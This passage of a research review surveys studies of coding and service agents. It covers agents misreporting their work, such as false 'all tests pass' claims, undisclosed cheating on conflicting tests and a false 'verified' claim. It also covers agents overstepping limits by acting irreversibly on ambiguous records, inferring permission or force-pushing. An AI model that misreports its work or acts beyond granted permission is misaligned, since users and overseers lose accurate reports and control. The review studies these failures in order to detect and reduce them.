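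People catch clear false claims when something looks odd. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do items and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The user asked how that could be, and the agent counted again and got 10. A smaller error, such as a report of 11, might well have gone unnoticed.

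A clear but false report may therefore be the most dangerous of the four, though a clear claim is also the easiest to check. Anyone who reads "all tests pass" can rerun the tests. The argument also depends on people asking about reports they don't understand. If they accept those reports anyway, a false report that nobody can follow does just as much harm and is harder to catch.

Reports can be made clearer without becoming less accurate. Jiang and colleagues had a checker model compare agents' replies with the full record of the work. It found an average of 0.73 factual errors and 0.68 missing key results in each ordinary reply. Spelling out what a reply must contain reduced the combined average from 1.41 to 1.07 and made more replies usable. These averages don't show how often the same reply has both faults.

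### How often reports are wrong

Misreporting played a part in nearly a quarter of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions, but they included only cases in which a developer objected. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from a public collection of coding sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, and compared each report with the conversation and tool outputs before it. In 162 reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported, and 100 of those reports had more than one.

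The researchers examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The agent had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try.

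Sorting out a challenged report took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures exclude false claims that nobody noticed.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports more favorable results. Fourteen combinations of models and coding tools worked on small projects, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The two results are compatible because this test counted only that fault, while Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, including honest mistakes.

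Agents do not always disclose problems they know about. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) covers 467 episodes in which agents cheated on tasks whose test conflicted with the written specification. Judges found that 259 of the agents' reports, or 55 percent, disclosed the conflict at least partly, with large differences between models. That count includes even reports that mentioned the special behavior without explaining that it violated the specification. A user who read that the code "handles the test inputs separately" might not realize that this was the problem.

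### What reports leave out

A report can also mislead by omission. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions, using the same public collection as Yang and colleagues. They defined omission as the share of actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

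Across 5,115 sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6 percent of the agent's actions and referred to about one in eleven. The share left out is high mostly because reports are short, and few supervisors would want one that listed every file the agent opened. The method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so even a perfect report of that length could cover only 7 percent of the actions.

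The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A supervisor therefore can't use a sparse report as a warning that the work went badly.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. Let C(R, X) be the share of the steps in report R that also appear, in the same order, in X, which is either the plan P or the log L. Their measure is

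repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads the file and edits it twice, but reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the test. All three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log. The repair score is the share of reported steps that match the plan minus the share that match the log, so here it is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. This score tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

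Part of that correlation comes from the definition. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence of reported steps that matches the plan also matches the log, so repair can't be above zero. The individual cases are more convincing. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported pushing its changes, but the log contained no push.

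Xu and colleagues asked which facts about the work a reader can recover, which is closer to what a supervisor needs to know. For the same 37 tasks, a language model used the records of the agents' work to write 4,799 questions about topics such as failures, decisions and remaining risks. A reader model then answered them from different material.

| What the reader model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
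| Everything that appeared in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

In one task, an agent noticed that after a password change, some users returning on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. A reader with the full record found this risk in all three attempts, while a reader with only the reports never did.

Some of the questions concern details a supervisor doesn't need. On 125 questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions, readers still scored 55 percent from the reports and 91 percent from the full record. The readers were models, so these figures show what the reports contain, not how well people would do with them.

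One human annotator estimated that 55 percent of the missing information concerned things that the reports mentioned without enough detail to answer the question, and another estimated 59 percent. For example, one report referred to a "fake psql" test but didn't identify the two scripts involved or explain what each one did. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact made no measurable difference to scores, but adding the supporting detail raised them by 19 percentage points compared with the mention alone. A checklist of topics that a report must mention would therefore miss much of the problem.

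### Progress reports and audits of claims

A supervisor who looks in halfway through also needs to know how far the work has got. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether an agent reports this accurately in simulated customer service for a telecom company. The agent had to end each message with a tag showing whether it was still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. The researchers worked out the right tag from the state of the simulated system.

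Seven of the 11 models that completed the full set of tasks usually included the tag. Tags from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90 percent of the time before the models acted and 87 to 89 percent of the time after the task was complete. In between, they were right only 6 to 12 percent of the time, mostly because they named a stage that the model had already passed. Tags from Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74 to 100 percent of the time in between, but only 48 to 64 percent of the time once the task was complete, when the wrong tags described finished work as unfinished.

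Overstating progress can lead a supervisor to stop supervising too early, which is a different problem from the time wasted when an agent understates it. In one run, a model reported a task complete at a measured internet speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. In separate scripted tasks, false reports of completion rose from 6 to 64 percent when the researchers removed a tool the model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. Some models may have used "completed" to mean only their own part of the work, which a supervisor could easily misunderstand.

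Reminding models to report raised accuracy by at most 9 percentage points in those scripted tasks, far less than the drop in accuracy that most models showed before the final stage. The tags are meant for software, so the experiment tests whether progress reports are accurate, not whether people can understand them.

Anthropic instructs Claude Fable 5 to check every claim against a tool result from the session before reporting progress, and to say what it hasn't verified. If tests fail, the model should include the output, and if it skipped a step, it should say so. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports. That is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the rates before and after.

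The instruction may also help less with the errors that Yang and colleagues found. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had tool results for the merge, the tests and the push. An audit would have caught the mistake only if it had checked whether those results showed that the right pull request had changed.

When the agent does the audit, the user still can't see the evidence. The developer in the login example would have to trust that the agent compared its claims with the right outputs. A separate model could do the comparison instead. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the kinds of error they had identified. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, those figures were 60 and 79 percent. A supervisor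 could use such a detector without reading the whole record, but would still have to understand the claims it flagged.

### Whether people catch fewer errors

Studies have shown that people often can't understand reports that depend on context they haven't seen, and that reports leave out or misstate parts of the work. It is reasonable to infer that people miss more errors when a report depends on such context, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether they do.

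The closest experiments show that checking is hard even when the evidence is available. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and they knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee the code was correct. They still left 43 of the 71 defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

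A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern is real, an unexplained label could conceivably make some readers more careful, while others might give up and accept the result. The size of the label's effect is unknown.

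Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that presented an agent's work more clearly by listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using the interface half the time. They were right 77 percent of the time with it and 73 percent without it, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small group. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the interface and 3.6 without it. This fits the worry about clear but false reports, although 12 people are too few to settle it.

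In a direct test, researchers could plant errors in an agent's work and give people one of two reports on it. Both reports would contain the same claims, but one would use the agent's own labels and the other would explain them. The researchers could then measure how many errors people caught, how long they took and how many questions they asked.

### Access to hidden reasoning

An agent may also refer to its hidden reasoning, for example by writing that the password can't be the cause "for the reasons I worked through earlier". A user who sees only a summary of that reasoning can't check the claim unless the summary includes those reasons.

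Companies differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave both users and developers the full reasoning of the models surveyed. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave developers the full reasoning and showed users a summary. Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 warns that the model may decline requests to write out its reasoning word for word, and recommends asking for a short explanation or a summary of its actions.

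When OpenAI began hiding its models' full reasoning in 2024, it said it wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs of trouble, which works only if training hasn't taught the model to make it presentable. But unpolished reasoning can contain unsafe material, so the company didn't want to show it to users. It also cited its competitive position. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* explains that a competitor can use full reasoning to train a cheaper model that imitates the original.

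According to the same article's headline, developers complain that they can no longer see where a model went wrong. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proposes a compromise in which access depends on a person's expertise, purpose and use of the model. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues for full access for businesses that use AI in critical applications, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision records that regulators can audit.

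Wider access would not make checking easy. Asimov Addendum points out that outsiders have few ways to tell whether a summary matches the full reasoning, or whether the full reasoning matches how the model reached its answer. More detail about the process can also mislead. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who saw a flowchart of an agent's steps recognized 39 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 65 percent for people who saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, which weakens the comparison, but several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

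A supervisor can check many claims without the agent's reasoning. In the login example, the developer could check the explanation if the reply described the two clocks and included their readings. The reasoning matters more when an agent has noticed a problem and left it out of its report. In the cheating episodes, judges found that in 454 of 467 cases the agent's reasoning showed it had recognized the conflict with the specification, but they found at least partial disclosure in only 259 reports. In at least 195 episodes, someone who read the reasoning could have learned of a conflict that the judges did not find disclosed in the report.

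## Consent to actions when only the agent has seen the evidence

A report on finished work comes too late for a user who would have refused part of it. Suppose instead that the agent in the login example pauses before changing the server and asks, "Apply the H2 fix to tz.env?" The developer wants a working test and says yes. The agent now has permission, but the developer doesn't know the change will also move the times on the nightly sales report.

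### What informed consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, patients give fully informed consent to medical treatment when they are capable of deciding, have received a full account of the treatment, understand it, and agree voluntarily.

| Condition | In medicine | In the request to apply "the H2 fix" |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The doctor explains the purpose, risks and alternatives | Fails: the agent leaves out the sales report |
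| Understanding | The patient grasps the explanation | Fails: the developer can't tell what H2 is |
| Voluntariness | Nobody threatens the patient into agreeing | Holds: the developer is free to refuse |
| Capacity | The patient is able to make such decisions | Holds: the developer could judge the change if they knew what it was |

People also consent to an act "under a certain description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. The developer agreed to "the H2 fix", not to changing the times on a report that other people read. A doctor who explains a treatment in obscure Latin violates the requirement if they could foresee that the patient wouldn't understand, even if they only meant to impress. A coined label can also keep a user from understanding what they are agreeing to, even if no one meant to impress or mislead them.

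A doctor can't tell a patient everything, so the law must define what a doctor has to mention. One standard is whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. By that standard, the agent could omit the two causes it had ruled out, but would have to mention the sales report. Riskier actions also require more careful consent. Changing a setting that can be restored in a minute requires far less than surgery does, so careful consent matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

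### What a request takes for granted

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested actions where only the agent has seen the evidence. In their running example, a user tells an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". By saying "the", the user takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits the name, which linguists call a presupposition. Listeners normally accept presuppositions unless they have evidence against them, so someone who hears "my sister is visiting" accepts that the speaker has a sister. If the agent's search finds two reservations for Sophia Silva, the agent has a reason to object, but the user may not know about it.

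The researchers propose a rule for when an agent may act. Every claim behind the act has to meet at least one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- The agent has seen that the claim holds.
- The agent has asked about it, and the user has settled it in favor of the act or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent has told the user about it while the act can still be undone.

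In symbols, let Π(u) be the claims that a request u rests on. Treat each claim φ as the set of situations in which it is true, and let σ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed. Q contains the claims the agent has raised with the user as open questions, V the claims the user has settled or waved through, and D the claims the agent has disclosed in time. Then

the agent may act ⇔ for every φ in Π(u): σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D

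Here φ is the claim that exactly one reservation fits. If a search that lists every match returns one, then exactly one reservation fits in every situation that remains possible (the set σ), so σ ⊆ φ and the agent may cancel it. If the search returns two, σ and φ don't overlap, so the claim is false. The agent then has to ask which reservation the user means, or cancel one and tell the user while they can still reverse it.

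American agency law contains a similar idea. Zhao and colleagues quote a 1958 restatement of that law, under which an agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily isn't authorized to act on it.

The rule requires less than informed consent does, because it allows the agent to disclose after acting, which gives the user a veto but no choice beforehand. The definition also sets no standard for how clear the question or the disclosure has to be. An agent that wrote "FR-5832 also matched" would arguably have told the user about the second reservation, even if the user had no idea what FR-5832 was.

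### What agents did about a second record

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests of this kind, in areas such as travel and cloud storage. An agent could search, open a record, and take one action that it couldn't undo. The researchers varied what the search returned and ran each agent 80 times per version. Nobody was there to answer a question, so a run broke the rule if the agent acted on one of two matching records.

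| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted in most runs | All runs by earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 33 of 36 | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 32 of 36 | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 29 of 35 | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 23 of 36 | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
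| Both matches | 6 of 36 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted far more often when they had only a count of the matching reservations than when they had the full list, even though both showed that two matched. Llama 4 Maverick canceled, deleted or otherwise acted in all 80 runs with a count of two, although it always answered "two" when the researchers asked separately how many records matched. Similarly, the role-playing models could say what a character had heard and then ignore it when writing the character's lines.

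Agents that opened the second record before doing anything else acted in 8 percent of runs, compared with 74 percent for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that opening the record made the difference, because more cautious agents may be more likely to open it. The result for gpt-oss-120b is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only how much it reasoned. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8 to 95 percent, and the share in which it acted fell from 95 to 3 percent. The three newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count.

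A user can also state a false claim outright. In another set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and adds, "It is empty", but the folder's record shows one item. Among the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, the false claim reduced how often they acted from 67 to 28 percent. The agents seem to have checked the user's claim against the record. Telling an agent "there is only one" reservation had the opposite effect. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match, it raised how often they acted from 65 to 78 percent, even though the count was two. So a user's confidence about something they haven't seen can make a mistake more likely.

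Disclosing afterward didn't help much either. Thirteen earlier agents ran a version in which they could reverse the action. Twelve of them acted at least sometimes after seeing a count of two, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs where they did. Qwen3.5-27B often disclosed the other match too late, mentioning it in its final message in 63 percent of the runs where it had taken an irreversible action despite the count.

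The exact rates depend on the prompt, which stated only the agent's role. With an added line telling agents to ask when several records match, the earlier agents acted on a count of two in 9 percent of runs instead of 54 percent. But 16 of the 36 agents then acted in at most a quarter of the runs with only one match, so many had become reluctant to act at all. The comparison between a count and a list is more reliable than either rate alone, because both used the same prompt.

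### When the search tool hides the second record

Even the newest models nearly always acted when the search returned only one of two matches, with no sign of the other. Blaming them for this would be unfair, because the search tool's description suggested that it returned every match.

No agent could do better, because an agent can choose its next step based only on what it has seen so far. If nothing it is allowed to look up differs between the case where one record exists and the case where two exist, it sees the same things in both. It is therefore equally likely in both cases to act before asking the user anything. A warning in the prompt may lower that probability, but it must lower it equally in both cases.

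The experiment's results were consistent with this. When the search returned only the first match, the added line made most of the earlier agents much less likely to act. But with the line in place, no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 percentage points between cases with one matching record and cases with two. An agent that followed the rule strictly would have to ask every time it used such a tool, including the many times when only one record exists. The better remedy is to have the tool report when there are more matches.

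Zhao and colleagues also tested the problem in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop. One of its tools finds a customer by name and zip code and returns only the first match. No two customers in the original data share both, so to expose the flaw, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. They ran 13 earlier agents with four versions of the tool, while another model played a customer who knew their own street address.

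| What the tool returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer exists | – | – | – | 66% |
| First match, when that is the other customer | 26% | 92% | 28% | 12% |
| First match, average of both orders | 13% | 46% | 14% | 38% |
| Every match | 4% | 30% | 11% | 55% |
| Every match, with street numbers partly hidden | 1% | 8% | 64% | 65% |
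| No account until the customer's street matches one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Returning every matching profile prevented most of the wrong changes, but agents then read both profiles and often repeated the other customer's details. Hiding part of each address caused a different leak. To identify the right account, agents asked customers to choose between addresses such as "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street", which revealed the other person's street.

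The last version, the street check, asks for the customer's street and compares it with the records on the server. The agent never receives the other account, so the zeros follow from the design. The test did show that agents completed as many tasks as when only one customer existed. This result assumes an honest customer who knows their address. Anyone else who knew the address would also pass, so a real shop would still need a proper login.

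Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations when the tool returned the other customer first. They never changed the wrong account when the tool returned every match, but they completed only 11 of 80 tasks, mostly because they asked for an email address the simulated customer didn't have.

Asking the customer could also produce worthless permission. Across these tests, the two models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning whether it was the right one. Ten of these changes followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the two accounts. In the other four cases, the agent falsely described the account as verified, and the customer, who had no way to check, gave permission to continue on that basis.

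This exact flaw is probably uncommon outside benchmarks. Of 418 search tools, the researchers found only four that clearly returned just the first of several matching records, and three of those were in benchmarks. A milder form is common. About 40 percent of the non-benchmark tools that limit their results didn't indicate that they had left any out, though nearly all of these returned at least ten. In most cases, the underlying service had reported that there were more results, but the tool dropped that information before it reached the agent.

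Agents also guess when nothing is hidden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else.

### What people see when an agent asks permission

In many products, the agent's software stops before certain actions and asks the user to approve them. These permission prompts let the user decide before anything happens, but they don't fully solve the problem, because a coding agent's prompt typically shows the command without showing what it will do.

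*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. In one example, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file and gets a request to approve a shell script that begins by checking whether the file exists. The user has to read code to find out whether the agent is about to do what they asked.

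A user who reads the code before approving it may still not know what it will do. The command "cargo build" normally compiles a program, but if the project includes a malicious component, the same command can read the key that gives access to the user's other machines. The approval prompt looks harmless either way. In this case, the agent doesn't know about the theft either, so a better explanation from it wouldn't help. As Zhong and colleagues point out, neither the user nor the agent can reliably tell what a command will do to the files.

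Developers don't always read an agent's permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission. About 48 percent of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people probably overstate how careful they are. One interviewee recalled approving an action and then watching the agent do something else.

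Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in the company's earlier article. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, who may well reject more such commands. Anthropic also has a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But the decline within sessions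 fits what Gomes and McPeak write about the coding tool Cursor, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Attention doesn't fully explain the difference, because plans are more open to disagreement than routine commands. Still, the difference suggests that people exercise judgment when they see what the agent is trying to achieve and have a real choice to make.

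Describing each action in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action, another had a model review the actions for them, and the rest set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

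The group with standing rules blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which deferred most decisions, and then often said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval. Yan measures excess against the original request, so some of these approvals may have been deliberate decisions to let the agent do more, which the study can't distinguish from inattentive clicks.

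### Whether a click is consent

Philosophers disagree about whether people can validly consent to something they haven't understood. Some think a patient has to understand the main facts, because otherwise they haven't made a decision of their own. Others think it's enough for the doctor to explain clearly and give the patient a fair chance to understand, so a patient who ignores the explanation and agrees has still given valid consent.

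The second view is more favorable to permission prompts, and it makes consent depend on how clear the prompt is. A developer who skims a clear sentence about the sales report still had a fair chance to understand it. It is harder to say that "Apply the H2 fix to tz.env?" gives the developer a fair chance, although they could have asked what H2 was. If the prompt doesn't mention the sales report, the developer has no reason to ask about it, and their approval can't reasonably count as consent to changing it on either view.

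More disclosure doesn't always help. Medical consent forms can list so many risks that patients understand less, and a person who receives a hundred prompts in an afternoon has much the same problem. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Such prompts are tiring, and they mainly undermine understanding. They aren't coercion, which philosophers usually define as a threat to make someone seriously worse off.

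A product can also treat the original request as approval for later steps. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chat app created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the request. A user who has chosen that setting expects to be asked, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the inference off except by removing the agent's access to the tool. A draft does little harm, though, and the products have changed since.

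Anthropic's automated check has trouble with the same inference. In an early evaluation, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent took this to cover force-pushing, which overwrites the existing history and which the user had not agreed to.

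### Delegating without wanting the details

Many users would rather not approve each step, and this can be sensible. Some patients similarly ask their doctor to skip the options and decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one defense of this, which is that patients may waive informed consent because it is a right, not a duty. Such waivers seem fairly easy to accept if the patient can take back control at any time. A developer who turns off the prompts before an overnight job may fully understand what they are agreeing to.

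Experience seems to make users more willing to give blanket approval. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, writes that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and that the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, which suggests that they are still watching. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed deliberately gave blanket approval and understood its limits, which kept passwords, certain commands or sensitive code out of the agent's reach.

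Permission settings don't show why users chose them, though. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have either turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some surely made a considered choice, while others may just have been tired of clicking. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

Delegation may also make people safer. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to the check alone. An automated check could protect users better than their own approval does when they approve almost everything. But if the purpose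 of consent is to leave the decision with the user, neither the check nor a prompt they don't understand achieves it.

Bioethicists are usually wary of a patient's advance consent to whatever the doctor thinks best, and the same caution applies to instructions given to agents. If a user asks an agent to cancel "the" reservation and the agent finds two, the user has let the agent decide how to cancel, but hasn't knowingly let it choose which flight. A broader instruction, such as "cancel whichever one you like", would cover that choice only if both reservations were the user's, because the user can't waive another customer's rights.

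For people to be able to take back a waiver, they also need to hear about surprises, or they won't know they have a reason to. A developer who says "do whatever it takes to fix the test" has probably authorized the change to tz.env, and doesn't need to hear about H1, H2 and H3. But the people who read the sales report haven't delegated anything, and the developer can warn them that the times will change only if the agent mentions it.

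## Instructions, rewriting and interface changes that reduce the failure

Mentioning the sales report helps the developer only if they can understand what the agent writes about it. Developers who build products on an existing model usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions, have another model rewrite its replies, or change what the product displays. Jiang and colleagues tested instructions and rewriting.

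### Six ways to write the same reply

Jiang and colleagues picked 256 points in their collaborations where an agent was about to reply, 32 for each of the eight models. They prioritized replies that came after compaction or at the start of a later session. At each point, they kept the earlier work fixed and had the agent write the reply under six conditions, so any difference between the replies came from how the agent wrote them, not what it had found.

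In three conditions, the agent wrote in its working context, with everything it had read and written still in front of it:

- Default: the agent got no instruction about the reply.
- Notice: the researchers added a statement to the system prompt that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies, and none of its tool calls, tool outputs, documents or notes.
- Requirements: the researchers put a message right before the reply. It repeated the notice and told the agent to answer the user's latest message first, report what it did, the result and the next step, point to where the user can check the evidence, and define any name the user hasn't seen.

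In the other three conditions, the agent wrote in a new conversation. In the "separate pass" condition, it received the user's view and the record of its work. In the "fact list" condition, a list of results that the agent had extracted from its work replaced the record. The last condition was a separate pass with the requirements added.

| Condition | Failure rate | Reduction from default, in points (95% interval) | Errors and omissions per reply |
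|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 52% | – | 1.41 |
| Notice | 50% | 2.7 (−5.2 to 11.2) | 1.34 |
| Requirements | 43% | 9.8 (3.0 to 16.8) | 1.07 |
| Separate pass | 47% | 5.1 (−0.4 to 10.9) | 1.37 |
| Fact list | 49% | 3.1 (−2.0 to 8.1) | 1.45 |
| Separate pass with requirements | 42% | 10.2 (2.3 to 18.1) | 1.16 |

Only the two conditions with requirements clearly beat the default. In the working context, the requirements reduced the number of failed replies from 134 to 109, while the notice reduced it to 127. Moving to a new conversation made no measurable difference when the requirements were included.

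The requirements also made replies more accurate. The average reply had 0.53 errors, down from 0.73, and 0.54 omissions, down from 0.68. The researchers don't report comparing the checker model's counts with human judgments, as they did for the reader model. The checker also listed problems that a reply played down, but the researchers left those out of the count.

### Why the notice barely helped

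The notice gives the agent a fact and leaves it to work out what to do. The agent would have to recognize that "H2" comes from its own notes, realize that the developer can't interpret it, and decide to explain it. The requirements spell out the last step. In the login example, the difference might look like this:

> Before: H1 and H3 are out.
>
> After: I also checked the test account's password and the database's speed, and found nothing wrong with either (the results are in notes.md).

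This explanation fits the earlier experiments in which models had information about what a character could perceive but didn't use it. Jiang and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, that models can write for the user but that having information about the reader isn't enough to make them do so.

However, the two instructions also differ in position. The notice was in the system prompt, ahead of a history that could grow to 60,000 tokens (word fragments) before compaction, while the requirements came immediately before the reply. The notice might have worked better just before the reply, and the requirements might have worked worse in the system prompt, but the researchers tested neither. The interval for the notice extends to a reduction of 11 points, so the data don't rule out a benefit as large as that of the requirements.

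The agent received both instructions after it had finished the work. It might have coined fewer labels if it had known from the start who would read its reply, but this design couldn't test that.

The requirements are harder to position in a live session. The researchers were replaying sessions and knew where each reply would come, but in a live session the software can detect that the agent has finished only when the reply arrives. A developer could wait for the reply and ask for a second version, which takes another call to the model, or attach the requirements to every batch of tool outputs. For similar reminders, Anthropic offers developers a temporary system message that disappears from the model's context when the next user message arrives, so old copies don't pile up.

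### Rewriting by a second model

Sometimes a developer can't change the agent's prompt, or the reply already exists. For these cases, Jiang and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite the agent's default reply once under the same requirements. They also gave it the user's request and the record of the work, and told it to use only facts from the record and keep whatever was correct.

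After rewriting, the number of failed replies fell from 134 to 91, or from 52 to 36 percent, a drop of 16.8 points (interval 10.1 to 24.2). Errors per reply fell from 0.73 to 0.54 and omissions from 0.68 to 0.59, so the rewrites were no less accurate on average.

In one reply, Claude Opus 5 wrote that "read_file" cuts files off at about 8,000 characters. The user had never seen a tool by that name. The second model could change it to "the file-viewing tool" because it had the record. A copy editor with only the reply could have improved the grammar of "it was H2" but couldn't have found out what H2 was.

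Jiang and colleagues also had five people judge the original reply and the rewrite at 83 of these points. Each person saw one version per point and didn't know that another existed. On average, 52 percent of the people failed an original and 32 percent failed a rewrite, a difference of 20 percentage points (interval 9.5 to 32.1).

This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies. The requirements closely match what the reader model checks for, so an agent could pass its checks without making replies easier for people to understand. The blind comparison largely rules out this problem for rewriting, but there was no such comparison for the requirements message alone.

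Rewriting may also spoil some good replies. At the 83 points, the reader model failed 42 originals and 31 rewrites. It failed the original and passed the rewrite at 21 points, so it passed the original and failed the rewrite at 10. Some of those 10 failures are probably the reader model's mistakes.

Rewriting helped much less in another setting. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent collects web pages and takes notes, and a second agent writes a research report from them. Reports could get harder to read as the first agent gathered more. In one example, the readability score of a report about insurance companies fell from 59.3 after three rounds of gathering to 54.8 after ten.

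The researchers then had a model rephrase the ten-round reports with less jargon and more definitions. The average readability score across ten questions rose from 51.66 to 51.92, where 50 means as readable as a reference report. They call this a recovery, but a 0.26-point gain on so few questions is too small to mean much.

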